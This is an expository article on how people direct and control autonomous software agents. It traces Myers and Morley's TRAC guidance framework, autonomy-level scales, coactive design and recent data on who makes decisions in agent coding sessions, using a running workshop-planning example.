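# Human directability and control of autonomous software agents

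## What it means to direct an autonomous agent

Directability is a person's capacity to influence what an autonomous software agent decides, both before it starts a task and while it works. The agent does the work, but the person sets the task, specifies how to make certain choices, reserves others for themselves, and can change or stop the job partway through. Myers and Morley (2001), working at SRI International, formalized this idea in *Human Directability of Agents*, in which a human supervisor defines policies that influence the agents as they run. In *Directing Agent Communities* (2001), they tried it out on agents that controlled simulated trucks and helicopters gathering information after a hurricane. The agents in wide use in 2026 instead use a large language model to choose each action, but directing them raises much the same questions.

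Suppose an institute asks an agent to arrange a two-day workshop for 40 people. The agent must choose dates, book a venue, send the invitations and keep to a budget of 20,000 euros. It can read the organizer's calendar, search the web, write email and pay deposits. The organizer also has wishes that the request doesn't mention. She would rather nobody had to travel on a Sunday, she wants to see the venue contract before the institute commits to it, and she likes a certain college where an earlier workshop went well. Directability concerns how such wishes affect the agent's decisions, and what happens when she changes her mind partway through the planning.

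### Agents, autonomy and supervisors

Researchers have never agreed on what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that it persists among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool ...". The textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) repeats, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, so it includes thermostats.

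*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) uses a stricter test to decide which products to list. An agent must work with little oversight, pursue high-level goals, change its environment directly and cope with vague instructions. In practice, that meant making at least three tool calls without help and having write access to a computer. The workshop agent would probably qualify, but a chatbot that only suggests venues would not. The chatbot also gives a supervisor much less to direct, since a person has to act on its suggestions before they have any effect.

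For questions of control, an agent can be defined as software that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, observing the results as it goes. "Chooses" here refers to computation and does not imply human-like intention. Staufer and colleagues say the same of their own use of the word.

"Autonomy" causes more trouble because it has two meanings, and an agent can be autonomous in one sense but not the other. Myers and Morley mean permission, the extent to which an agent may make decisions on its own initiative. Russell and Norvig mean something closer to self-reliance. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cites their passage saying that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own percepts and learning. A workshop agent that has learned a great deal from past bookings, but may not spend money without approval,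 has plenty of autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense and little in Myers and Morley's. The reverse is true of a script that mails out reminders every Monday. Permission is the meaning that matters for directability, because a supervisor can adjust it from one day to the next and scales of "levels of autonomy" mostly measure it too.

The supervisor is the person who assigns the tasks and may guide, correct or stop the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses the wider term "user" for any entity, human or AI, that issues the initial request, because agents now call on other agents. If the workshop agent passes the hotel search to a second agent, it becomes that agent's user, but the organizer still bears the consequences of the hotel choice.

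### Directing compared with operating, programming and watching

A person who operates a tool by hand makes every decision and uses the software to carry each one out. The organizer could arrange the workshop this way, with an email program and a booking site. A person who directs an agent makes fewer decisions, each of which governs many actions. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its programming agent, advises users to give context and direction ("Delegate, don't dictate") and let the agent work out which files to read and which commands to run.

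Directing an agent is harder to distinguish from programming it in advance, since a person also writes a standing instruction such as "no Sunday travel" beforehand. But a developer writes the program before anyone has heard of this workshop, while the supervisor gives her guidance later, for her own case, and can change it during the task without changing the program. Myers and Morley had in mind settings too unpredictable for anybody to write out the solution beforehand. They also limited what guidance can do, since their strategy preferences only rank courses of action the agent already has. They liked the idea of later letting people define new behaviour at runtime, but warned that without careful control this could create incorrect or dangerous capabilities.

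Observing an agent is different from directing it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, treat these as separate requirements. People must be able to see what automated agents are doing and will do next (observability), and must be able to redirect them when they see a need (directability). A system can fail to meet both, as in a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) recount in *Coactive Design*. Scientists working with a robot in a desert could not see it execute their commands, which made problems hard to disentangle, and they had no authority over certain actions. A better camera would have helped them see what the robot was doing, but would not have given them that authority.

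A person may also have some power over an agent and still direct very little, if the power comes too late. Suppose an agent reports on Friday that it has booked a hotel and invited 40 people to it. The organizer can still say no, but she would lose a deposit and have to apologize to 40 people. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to programming agents that leave people in this accept-or-reject role. They want agents to expose control points, moments in a task at which a person's choice can change what follows. They call this property steerability and propose measuring it by comparing the actions an agent takes after a person intervenes at a control point (τ′) with the actions the intervention should have produced (τ*). The score is the average similarity over many interventions, S = E[sim(τ′, τ*)]. Somebody has to supply τ*, which is easy for "use the other venue" and rather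 hard for "make it feel less formal".

Johnson and colleagues use "directability" more broadly, for influence in both directions. On their account, the workshop agent directs the organizer when it warns her that the cheap rooms are nearly gone. Such warnings are important to teamwork, but how much control people keep over agents depends on the person's influence on the agent.

### The loop inside the agent

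Agents repeatedly observe, decide, and act. Myers and Morley designed their guidance for the older kind, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are its stored facts about the world, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has adopted to reach them. Rao and Georgeff (1995) described a practical interpreter for such agents, along with an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport.

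The plans come from a library. *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* (Myers and Morley, 2002) describes each plan as having a cue (the new goal or changed belief that triggers it), preconditions, and a body that lists actions and subgoals. At the start of each cycle, the interpreter collects all new goals and changes in belief. It then finds the applicable plans (those whose cue matches and whose preconditions hold), selects some, and turns them into intentions. It performs a limited number of steps on each intention before beginning the next cycle.

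Three plans from the same paper show where a supervisor can influence an agent. Each is a way for a vehicle's agent to handle a new task. The first starts the task at once and requires the vehicle to be available, the second postpones the task and requires the vehicle to be busy, and the third ignores the task and has no precondition. When the vehicle is available, both the first and third plans always apply. The preconditions do not determine which one the agent should follow, so the choice must depend on something else, such as the supervisor's guidance.

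A language-model agent runs a simpler loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The surrounding program, or harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request to call a tool, for example to run a command. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control then returns to the user. The message may be a report that the job is finished or a question.

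An agent can do a lot before that message. In Anthropic's example, a user types one request, to fix the failing tests in a file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and reports that all three pass. That is a short run; Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user.

The two designs partly correspond. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) matches beliefs to the newer agent's memory and picture of the world, and intentions to its written plans and queued tool calls. The plan library has no counterpart. A BDI interpreter lists the applicable plans before it selects one, so a rule can inspect the candidates and remove some. A language model goes straight to a tool call, so a rule has no alternatives to inspect unless the model happens to write them down. *Agentifying Agentic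 AI* (2025) recommends the older tradition to today's developers for its explicit structure, which is a fair point as far as control is concerned.

A supervisor can therefore influence a language-model agent at other points, such as in the prompt and just before a tool runs. In Anthropic's description, the model determines which tools to call, and the person controls whether those calls may execute. If the person refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue. Similarly, when the supervisor of Myers and Morley's agents withheld permission for a plan, the interpreter went to the next plan in its ranking.

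### Three decisions a person may want to influence

From the BDI loop Myers and Morley extract three classes of decision:

1. whether to respond to a new goal or event;
2. which plan to use, when several are applicable;
3. how to fill in the plan's variables.

Myers and Morley's formal language for guidance lets a supervisor direct an agent's decisions separately. Suppose a speaker tells the workshop agent that her train arrives at eleven, an hour after her talk. The agent must decide whether to respond, then whether to swap two talks or ask her to take an earlier train, and, if it swaps, which other speaker to move. An organizer may well care about only one of these decisions. Similarly, she might leave the whole search for a venue to the agent but insist on setting one variable, the dates, herself.

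Mistakes in the three classes also differ in how easy they are to notice. A bad choice of venue shows up on an invoice, but when the agent decides to ignore an email, there may be no sign of the mistake until the speaker arrives.

Much the same division, on a smaller scale, has reappeared in tests of language models. Lassiter and Bent describe a benchmark by Vyatkin and colleagues that sorts a model's output into the call itself, the name of the tool, and the arguments. An agent may make thirty tool calls, most of them searches and page views, while choosing the college over a hotel, and the choice may not happen at any of those calls. A supervisor who approves calls one at a time can approve all thirty without seeing the decision she cared about.

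The first decision has also partly passed from the person to the agent. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a basic pattern in which the user decides that there is something to respond to and starts the loop with a prompt, and the model stops when it judges that it has finished or needs more context. Events during the run still call for a decision, but they arrive as text in a tool's output, where a notice that six invitations bounced may be one line among hundreds.

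### Four needs and one assumption

Myers and Morley were thinking of long jobs with many tasks, some only partly defined at the start, in changing environments. They compared the supervisor to a good manager, who gives directions along with the assignment, checks on progress and occasionally interrupts. They complained that most agent systems of the time either gave people no way to get involved or needed a person at every step, and that four things were missing between these extremes.

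- *Flexible delegation*: people can assign tasks in general terms, without writing out the procedure. "Find a venue for 40 within reach of the station" should be enough.
- *Adaptability*: the agents, and the means of controlling them, can cope with unexpected events and changed requirements, such as a budget that shrinks by a quarter.
- *Mixed-initiative control*: person and agent work together in a way that uses the strengths of each, so that either may take the next step. The organizer may ring the college herself because she knows the manager.
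- *Visibility*: people can see how the delegated tasks are getting on.

Their own system did not meet all four equally well. It let supervisors adjust the detail and timing of reports, because too much information can be as unhelpful as too little. Its support for mixed initiative was more limited, since only the human could control the agent's autonomy. They listed as future work an agent that would open a discussion when guidance interfered with its goal, instead of simply following the guidance as theirs did.

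All this assumes, as Myers and Morley state, that the agent could do the whole job alone. Its plan library covers everything its tasks require, and the agent never depends on the supervisor for knowledge. Guidance customizes the agent's behavior rather than supplying missing skills.

If an agent can do a task alone, its supervisor can give as much or as little direction as she likes, and if she gives none, she loses only the chance to have the task done her way. If the agent can't do the task alone, the work stalls without her direction. Johnson and colleagues make the same distinction between hard dependence, where one party lacks a capacity the task requires, and soft dependence, where help is optional but improves the result. One of their examples is a robot, built by Terrence Fong, that asked a person questions such as "Are these rocks?" If no answer came in time, the robot decided for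 itself, which required it to be able to make some decision about rocks without help.

A supervisor can also use the assumption to decide what to do when something goes wrong. If the college takes bookings only by telephone and the agent has no telephone, the organizer can't get the college by rewording her preference. She needs to give the agent a new tool or phone the college herself.

Taken literally, the assumption is hard to reconcile with Myers and Morley's own case for guidance. They expect guidance to improve results in many applications, because few plan libraries match a human supervisor's experience and reasoning. In their 2002 paper, they add that human direction matters most in domains too complex for anyone to formalize behaviour for every eventuality. A plan library for such a domain can hardly cover them all. The sensible reading is that the agent can always finish its task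 somehow, though not always well, and that guidance conveys the supervisor's judgement as well as her preferences.

Nobody can check the assumption for a language-model agent by reading through a library, and the guidance is more mixed. Anthropic's guide recommends an instruction file that holds instructions, conventions and context together. The organizer's file might include "no Sunday travel", which is a preference, followed by "the college's conference office handles all bookings", which is a fact the agent lacked. Still, the assumption probably fits more agents now than it did in 2001. Wang and colleagues argue that for programming agents the bottleneck has moved from whether the agent can do the work to whether people can understand, trust and work with it.

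## Dividing decisions between a person and an agent

An organizer whose agent could arrange the whole workshop alone still has to choose which decisions to leave to it. Engineers faced this question long before language models, with machines that worked where people could not go. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. They ranked the possible ways to divide work between operator and computer on a ten-level scale, which writers on automation still quote and adapt. The table follows the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 and applies each level to booking the venue.

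| Level | What the computer does | Booking the venue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The organizer finds and books a venue herself |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | The agent lists every venue in town that holds 40 |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The agent shortlists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The agent recommends the college, and she books it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The agent books the college once she says yes |
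| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The agent books at noon unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agent books and sends her the confirmation |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | She hears of the booking if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | She hears of it if the agent's program rates it worth a message |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The agent books and disregards her emails |

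For the organizer, the biggest step is probably the one from level 5 to level 6. If she is on a train with no signal, the agent waits for her at level 5, but at level 6 it pays the deposit. From level 7 up, the agent decides in every case, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells her. The scale therefore combines how much the computer decides with how much the person knows, although a designer could set these separately. For example, an agent could book the venue without asking and still show her every step.

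The ten levels mostly describe deciding and acting, but much work comes before either. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each stage can have its own level. The organizer might let the agent collect prices and rank the venues by cost per head on its own, choose the venue herself after seeing the agent's recommendation, and then leave all 40 invitations to the agent. A single average level for the whole job, such as level 6, would not accurately describe any of these stages.

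The stages are harder to separate in a language-model agent because it makes choices while it gathers information. If the agent searches only for "conference hotels", it excludes the college before the organizer sees a shortlist. She still makes the decision, but only among the options the search returned.

### Levels named after the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what is left for the user to do.

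1. *Operator*: the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request. The organizer looks through venue websites and has the agent summarize the pages she opens.
2. *Collaborator*: both of them plan and carry out tasks. She can edit the agent's plan and take over its work at any time, so she might ring the college while it drafts the invitations.
3. *Consultant*: the agent leads, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. She can pause it, comment, and have it redo a step, but she may have no means of taking over.
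4. *Approver*: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants to do something consequential. She can list beforehand the actions that require her approval.
5. *Observer*: the user can read a log of what the agent does and press an emergency off-switch. She has no other influence.

An agent asks a consultant and an approver different kinds of questions. It might ask a consultant, "What matters to you in a venue?", and an approver, "I have chosen the college. May I pay the deposit?" The approver can reject the college, but the agent has already framed the choice.

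The paper treats the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. In its example, a user asks the same agent, with the same model, tools and computer, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The request is the same at all five levels, and only the user's role changes. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it may run all day without supervision.

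Each role ties the agent's initiative to the user's powers, so directability suffers as the agent takes the lead, because the person loses ways to intervene. This link is not technically necessary. An organizer may want an agent that works without consulting her, and also want to open the guest list halfway through and change it herself. This would combine the agent's initiative at level 4 with the user's powers at level 2. Feng and his co-authors offer their examples as descriptions of what each level could look like, so developers are free to build such an agent, but no single level on the scale describes it.

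### Where deployed agents fall on the scale

Feng also worked on the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which Staufer and colleagues applied the five levels to 30 products. Most products work at more than one level, so the results are given as a range of levels for each category.

| Category | Products | Usual levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
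| Enterprise platforms, while a person designs an agent | 13 | 1 to 2 |
| The same platforms, once the agent is running | | often 3 to 5 |

The ranges are rough. ChatGPT Agent, which belongs to the chat category, works at levels 2 to 4, and one product may offer both ordinary chat at level 1 and a "deep research" mode at level 3 or above. A person used to ordinary chat may not expect the deep research mode to do so much on its own.

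Browser agents give users the least room to intervene. Users of two of the five, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, can't easily steer the agent between sending a request and getting the result, so an organizer who remembered a clash of dates a minute after sending her request would struggle to correct it. Some browser agents stop for high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, and ChatGPT Agent asks for approval at checkout, but Staufer and colleagues found that Comet proceeds without such a check.

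On the enterprise platforms, a person chooses the triggers, actions and limits in advance, and the agent then starts whenever a trigger occurs. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but an agent triggered by a database change can work in the background without approval. If the institute built its workshop agent this way, each reply from a guest could start a run that nobody had asked for that day. The organizer who inherits the agent may have very little influence over it, but the person who designed it had plenty, so one level for "the user" is ambiguous about which person it describes.

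Twenty of the 30 products document a way to pause or stop the agent. Four that act on their own do not: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Even the observer at level 5 has an off-switch, so a product that really lacked one would fall outside the scale.

Any of the four may have a stop button that isn't publicly documented. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and some demonstrations, did not test how the agents behave, and described them as they stood on 31 December 2025. The Index also can't show how common low autonomy is among AI products generally, because it includes only products that reach at least level 2.

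### What a single scale hides

Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argued in 2004 that adjusting an agent's autonomy can mean several things. Autonomy has a descriptive dimension, which covers what the agent is able to do, and a prescriptive dimension, which covers what others allow or oblige it to do. A person can change the agent's capabilities, permissions or obligations, and circumstances can change what is possible at the time.

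The organizer might give her agent a telephone line, which adds a capability. She might let it spend 500 euros without asking, which is a permission, or require a report every evening, which is an obligation. The college may also close its booking system for the weekend, and the agent can then do less although nobody has changed its authority. When a booking fails, the organizer needs to know whether to change the agent's capabilities or its permissions. She doesn't need to settle the hard question of whether a telephone or a budget would make the agent more autonomous.

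After extensive work on adjustable autonomy, Johnson and colleagues came to see deciding what to adjust, and when, as its main challenge. A change in one place can affect the rest of the joint work in unpredictable ways. In the earlier *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had already judged levels of autonomy an insufficient basis for design because they neglect interdependence. Dividing the workshop into tasks and giving each to one party would leave out most of the coordination. The agent can't finish the invitations until the organizer settles the dates, which she can't do until the agent finds out when the college is free.

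Their alternative, coactive design, therefore starts from how the parties depend on each other. Interdependence covers both hard and soft dependence. Meeting one need can create another. A blind person relies on a guide dog to get around, and must then be able to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, an organizer who hands the bookings to an agent because she lacks time must then tell it about the date she promised a speaker over lunch.

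To find these relationships, the designer fills in a table that lists the job's subtasks and the capacities each one requires. The designer then considers different parties as the performer, with the others in support, and records the assessment in colours. For the performer, green means able to do the task, yellow not fully reliable, orange partly able, and red unable. For the supporter, orange means that the performer needs the help, yellow that help would make the result more reliable, green that it would make the work more efficient, and red that the supporter cannot help. With the agent as performer, part of the table for the workshop might look like this.

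| Subtask | Agent performing | Organizer supporting |
|---|---|---|
| Collect prices from venue websites | Green | Red: she has nothing to add |
| Judge whether a room suits discussion | Yellow: photographs can mislead | Yellow: she has been to the college |
| Negotiate a discount with the college | Orange: it can write but not telephone | Orange: she can ring the manager |
| Send 40 invitations | Green | Green: her address list would save a search |

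A designer can tell from this where the organizer should be able to step in. The organizer needs a way to comment on rooms before the agent rejects any, but probably doesn't need to watch it copy prices. The designer couldn't tell either of these things just from knowing that the agent works at level 3.

Supporting these relationships requires observability, directability and predictability. Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around. If the agent sends invitations as soon as the deposit clears one week but waits for the organizer the next, she will find it hard to work with even if she can see everything it does. Johnson and colleagues recommend enough of each property to support the relationships the designer has chosen, rather than as much as possible.

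They illustrate the method with results from the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams from eight countries competed on three simulated disaster-response tasks. These results are weak evidence about the design method itself, because the contest tested each team's programmers, operators and software together. The method is also harder to apply to language-model agents, because its first step is to list the tasks. Designers of a robot for known disaster tasks can do this, but the developer of a general-purpose agent doesn't know whether the next user will ask it to plan a workshop or prepare a tax return, so much of the analysis would fall to the person who deploys the agent.

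### The case for levels

A regulator or buyer comparing 30 products can't work through an interdependence table for each. Levels compress that information, which makes them useful as labels even though it is a fault in a design method. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organization's own agents by risk, adopts the five user roles for this purpose and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. It cites the SAE levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5, as a precedent for a scale that can anchor regulation and industry practice. A regulator or buyer can tell from the SAE level who has to monitor the road. At level 2, for instance, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver still has to watch the road.

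*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes autonomy certificates. A developer would give a third party, such as a government institute, a working agent and evidence that it behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The third party would run its own tests and, if satisfied, certify a maximum level for that agent with those tools in that environment. A workshop agent certified with calendar and email tools would need a new certificate if it gained the ability to make payments.

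In the proposed test, an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success threshold. If it falls short, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. The least help it needs to succeed determines its level. This test is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy and capability are separate. An agent may fail the first round because it lacks the skill to book a venue, or because its developer designed it to ask permission before using a skill it has. The success rate would not distinguish these cases, though a log of the user's actions might.

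A higher level of autonomy also does not always mean more risk. The same essay concludes that an agent that can earn money on its own is about as risky as one that can do so after a user clicks "approve". Levels can be compared only if everyone uses the same scale. Lassiter and Bent compare Feng's five user roles with a scale by Morris and colleagues, which names its levels after the AI's role. "Consultant" is level 2 on the Morris scale, where it refers to the AI, and level 3 on Feng's, where it refers to the person, so a contract that specified "a consultant-level agent" could mean either.

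A stronger defence of levels is that they predict how well people perform. Human-factors researchers combine the level with the stage of work into a "degree of automation", which is higher when a machine does more of the deciding and acting. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that a higher degree helps people while the automation works and harms them more when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies by the same group supported this view. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people knew less about the state of the system and coped worse with failures. If this holds for the workshop, the organizer who leaves everything to her agent saves the most time in an ordinary week but is least able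 to cope if it books the wrong month.

The meta-analysis had few data on professionals in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that its predictions apply there, and want research to start from the problems that designers of real systems face. They later analysed a realistic nuclear-plant scenario with trained crews and found no sign that more automation made failures harder to handle. Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure in that study was a valve that would not close, while the software guiding the crews kept working. Their prediction concerns failures of the automation itself, so the objection seems fair, but it only removes one piece of evidence against the prediction. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real work settings.

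### Who decides in coding sessions

The scales describe how people and agents could divide decisions. There is now a good deal of data on how they do so in programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions that about 235,000 people had with the company's agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026.

A language model read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions. It classified each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributed it to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the workshop, setting the budget would be planning and wording a search query would be execution. The choice between the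 college and a hotel is harder to classify, since the agent might treat it as a step while the organizer sees it as a large part of the workshop's purpose.

The shares give every decision equal weight. If the organizer chose the dates, the budget and the guest list and the agent chose the venue, she would have made 75% of the decisions, but the venue might have been the one she cared about.

In sessions where people left more decisions to Claude, it also worked for longer stretches unattended. In a typical session, the person wrote about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions after each. Claude averaged about eight actions per prompt where people made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where it made over 80% of the planning decisions.

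The model also rated each person's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating doesn't measure programming skill, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. In a typical novice session, a prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session.

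Much of that gap disappears after controlling for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the person's occupation and the model family. With those controls, Anthropic found that each step up in expertise came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more output, whereas the raw figures differ by a factor of more than two for actions and more than five for output.

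Success also rose with expertise. By the strictest measure, a session counted as a "verified success" only if the model classified the person's aim as achieved and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. With similar controls, 15% of novice sessions met this standard, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions at intermediate level or above. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. Occupation made less difference. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those run by people in software-related jobs were verified successes, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

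These correlations can't establish that people who know their field direct agents better and so get more out of them, though that may be true. Experts may choose tasks that suit an agent, or prepare their files better, in ways the controls miss. The same transcripts supplied both the expertise rating and the judgement of success, so a session in which Claude misunderstood a request and kept correcting the person could lower both, whatever the person knew. Explicit thanks or confirmation counted as evidence of success, and Anthropic suggests this is one reason managers scored so well. Anthropic also could not see whether anybody used the code afterwards.

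Anthropic's study doesn't show that leaving more execution to an agent causes better results, or that a novice would do better by writing longer instructions. Its evidence on directability is also limited, because a transcript records who made a decision but not who could have made it. Someone who made no execution decisions may have followed every command, ready to object, or may have been away. Anthropic also excluded non-interactive use, which makes up a substantial share of activity and in which people presumably make fewer decisions once the work has begun.

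## A formal language for guiding agents

Anthropic could work out who had made which decisions only afterwards, from transcripts. Myers and Morley wanted a supervisor to be able to specify this beforehand, with sentences such as "Consult when selecting locations for staging bases", which the agent would apply whenever it came to such a choice. Because their agents couldn't read English, each sentence needed a formal version that a program could compare with whatever the agent was about to do. Myers and Morley called their framework for this Taskable Reactive Agent Communities, or TRAC.

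The trucks and helicopters in the hurricane simulation belong to TIGER (TRAC Intelligence Gathering and Emergency Response), the prototype used to test TRAC. Each vehicle has its own agent. A coordinator agent collects requests from the rest of the relief effort, such as finding out which bridges are still standing or how much water a town needs, and matches each one with a free vehicle. Medical emergencies and evacuations interrupt this routine. The vehicles generally can't do all the work, so the agents often have to decide which tasks to drop.

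### Plans and their labels

The three plans for starting, postponing or ignoring a new task *t* have the same cue, the task's arrival. Myers and Morley (2002) write the plans out in full and give each a set of labels called features.

| Plan | Precondition | Body | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate-Response | The vehicle is available | Record that the vehicle is busy with *t*, then do *t* | Adopt |
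| Delay-Response | The vehicle is not available | Record *t* as pending | Adopt, Delay |
| Ignore-Response | None | Record *t* as ignored | Ignore |

Here the preconditions at least narrow the choice. Other plans have the same cue and preconditions and differ only in approach. Myers and Morley call these plans "operationally equivalent." Their example is a pair of route-finding plans, one that takes a long time to find the best route and one that quickly finds a route that is probably good enough. A supervisor might want the slow plan for a week of supply runs and the fast one for an ambulance, but the plans themselves don't specify these preferences.

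TIGER runs on PRS (the Procedural Reasoning System), an existing system for BDI agents. PRS already let programmers write further plans as policies for choosing between equivalent plans. That is little help to a relief coordinator who has never seen the plan library and doesn't know the names of its plans or their variables. She needs a vocabulary for describing plans by what matters to her.

Myers (2000), in *Domain Metatheories*, had proposed such a vocabulary for automated planning systems. A metatheory is a layer of labels over the plans and other things a system represents, and TRAC's guidance uses two kinds of these labels.

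- A *feature* is an attribute that distinguishes a plan from other plans for the same task. The slow route-finding plan has the features Optimal and Slow, and the quick one has Heuristic and Fast.
- A *role* is the capacity in which a plan uses some object, and it stands for one of the plan's variables. A route-finding plan might have variables named location.1 and location.2, with the roles Start and Destination.

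Roles let people refer to the same thing across different plans. In Myers's travel-planning example, a plan for flying has a variable for the airline, and a plan for going by sea has one for the cruise ship. Both variables have the role Carrier, so a traveller can restrict her choice of carrier without knowing that either variable exists.

Unlike preconditions, features have no effect until someone gives guidance that mentions them. Without such guidance, the interpreter doesn't check whether a plan is labeled Fast before running it.

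The travel metatheory also included measures, which rank features by some criterion. The affordability measure, for example, ranks camping above a motel and a motel above a hotel. Myers had not yet used measures for giving advice, and TRAC's guidance does not use them. A supervisor can ask for plans with the feature Cheap, if someone has defined it, but cannot directly express "the cheaper the better".

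### Describing actions and situations

A supervisor who talks about "abandoning a survey" has a kind of action in mind and probably doesn't care which plan in the library carries it out. TRAC represents a kind of action by an activity specification, which Myers and Morley define as a tuple of four parts:

α = ⟨F⁺, F⁻, R, φ⟩

F⁺ is the set of features a plan must have, and F⁻ the set it must not have. R is a set of roles, and φ is a logical condition on whatever fills them. For example,

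⟨{Survey}, {Heuristic}, {Start, Destination}, sector(Start) = sector(Destination)⟩

covers survey plans that don't use heuristics and that start and end in the same sector. The specification applies to plan instances, meaning plans with their variables filled in. The same plan can therefore match for a trip across town and fail to match for a trip to the coast.

Guidance also needs a way to express when it applies. A plan's preconditions generally test only what the agent believes about the world, whereas a supervisor may also care why the agent is doing something, or what else it is busy with. An agent context covers all of these:

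κ = ⟨Φ, Δ, A⟩

Φ is a set of logical formulas about the world that must hold according to the agent's beliefs, such as "in radio contact". Δ describes goals the agent must have, using features and roles for goals just as an activity specification does for plans. A is a set of activity specifications for plans the agent must already be carrying out. Φ, Δ and A correspond to the beliefs, desires and intentions of the BDI model.

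Goals nest inside other goals, and an agent may pursue several at once. Δ therefore distinguishes the current goal (the one for which the agent is now choosing a plan), the current goal together with the larger goals it serves, and all the agent's goals. Suppose a supervisor wants evacuation flights to carry a medic, and one agent is handling both an evacuation and a survey. If the rule's condition refers only to the current goal and the larger goals it serves, the rule covers just the evacuation flights. If the condition refers to all the agent's goals, the rule covers the survey flights too, and the supervisor may run out of medics.

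A makes a similar distinction for plans under way, but leaves out the plan for the current goal because guidance is supposed to influence the choice of that plan.

### Permission, consultation and preference

Under TRAC, an agent may do anything in its library unless the supervisor has said otherwise. Myers and Morley chose this permissive default because they had in mind work that requires a great deal of autonomy. The supervisor only has to write down the exceptions, which can take three forms.

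A permission requirement defines actions that the agent may take only after its supervisor approves them. One of TIGER's examples is "Obtain permission before abandoning survey tasks with Priority > 3", where priority ranges from 0 to 10. Formally, a permission requirement consists of an agent context and an activity specification. Whenever the agent's state matches the context, the agent must get approval for any action it is considering that fits the specification.

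Myers and Morley translate a variant of this sentence, about surveys that the operations manager requested. "Abandon" becomes a required feature of the action, and "survey" becomes a condition on the role Current-Task. The operations manager's request goes into the context as the goal that explains why the agent is doing the survey.

A consultation requirement specifies choices that the agent must pass to the supervisor, as in the sentence about staging bases. It consists of an agent context and a role, here Staging-Base. When the agent needs a value for a variable with that role, the supervisor supplies it. In the version that Myers and Morley translate, the requirement holds only while the agent is in radio contact, which is expressed in the context as a belief. Without this condition, a helicopter crew out of range would have to wait for an answer that couldn't reach them.

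The formal definition of consultation is narrower than the informal one. Myers and Morley also want to cover "Consult when determining a response to survey task failure", which concerns the choice of plan. The formal definition is based on roles, and a role stands for a variable inside a plan, so the definition can't express that choice. The supervisor could instead require the agent to ask permission for every possible response, but then she would get its proposals one at a time and never be asked which response to use.

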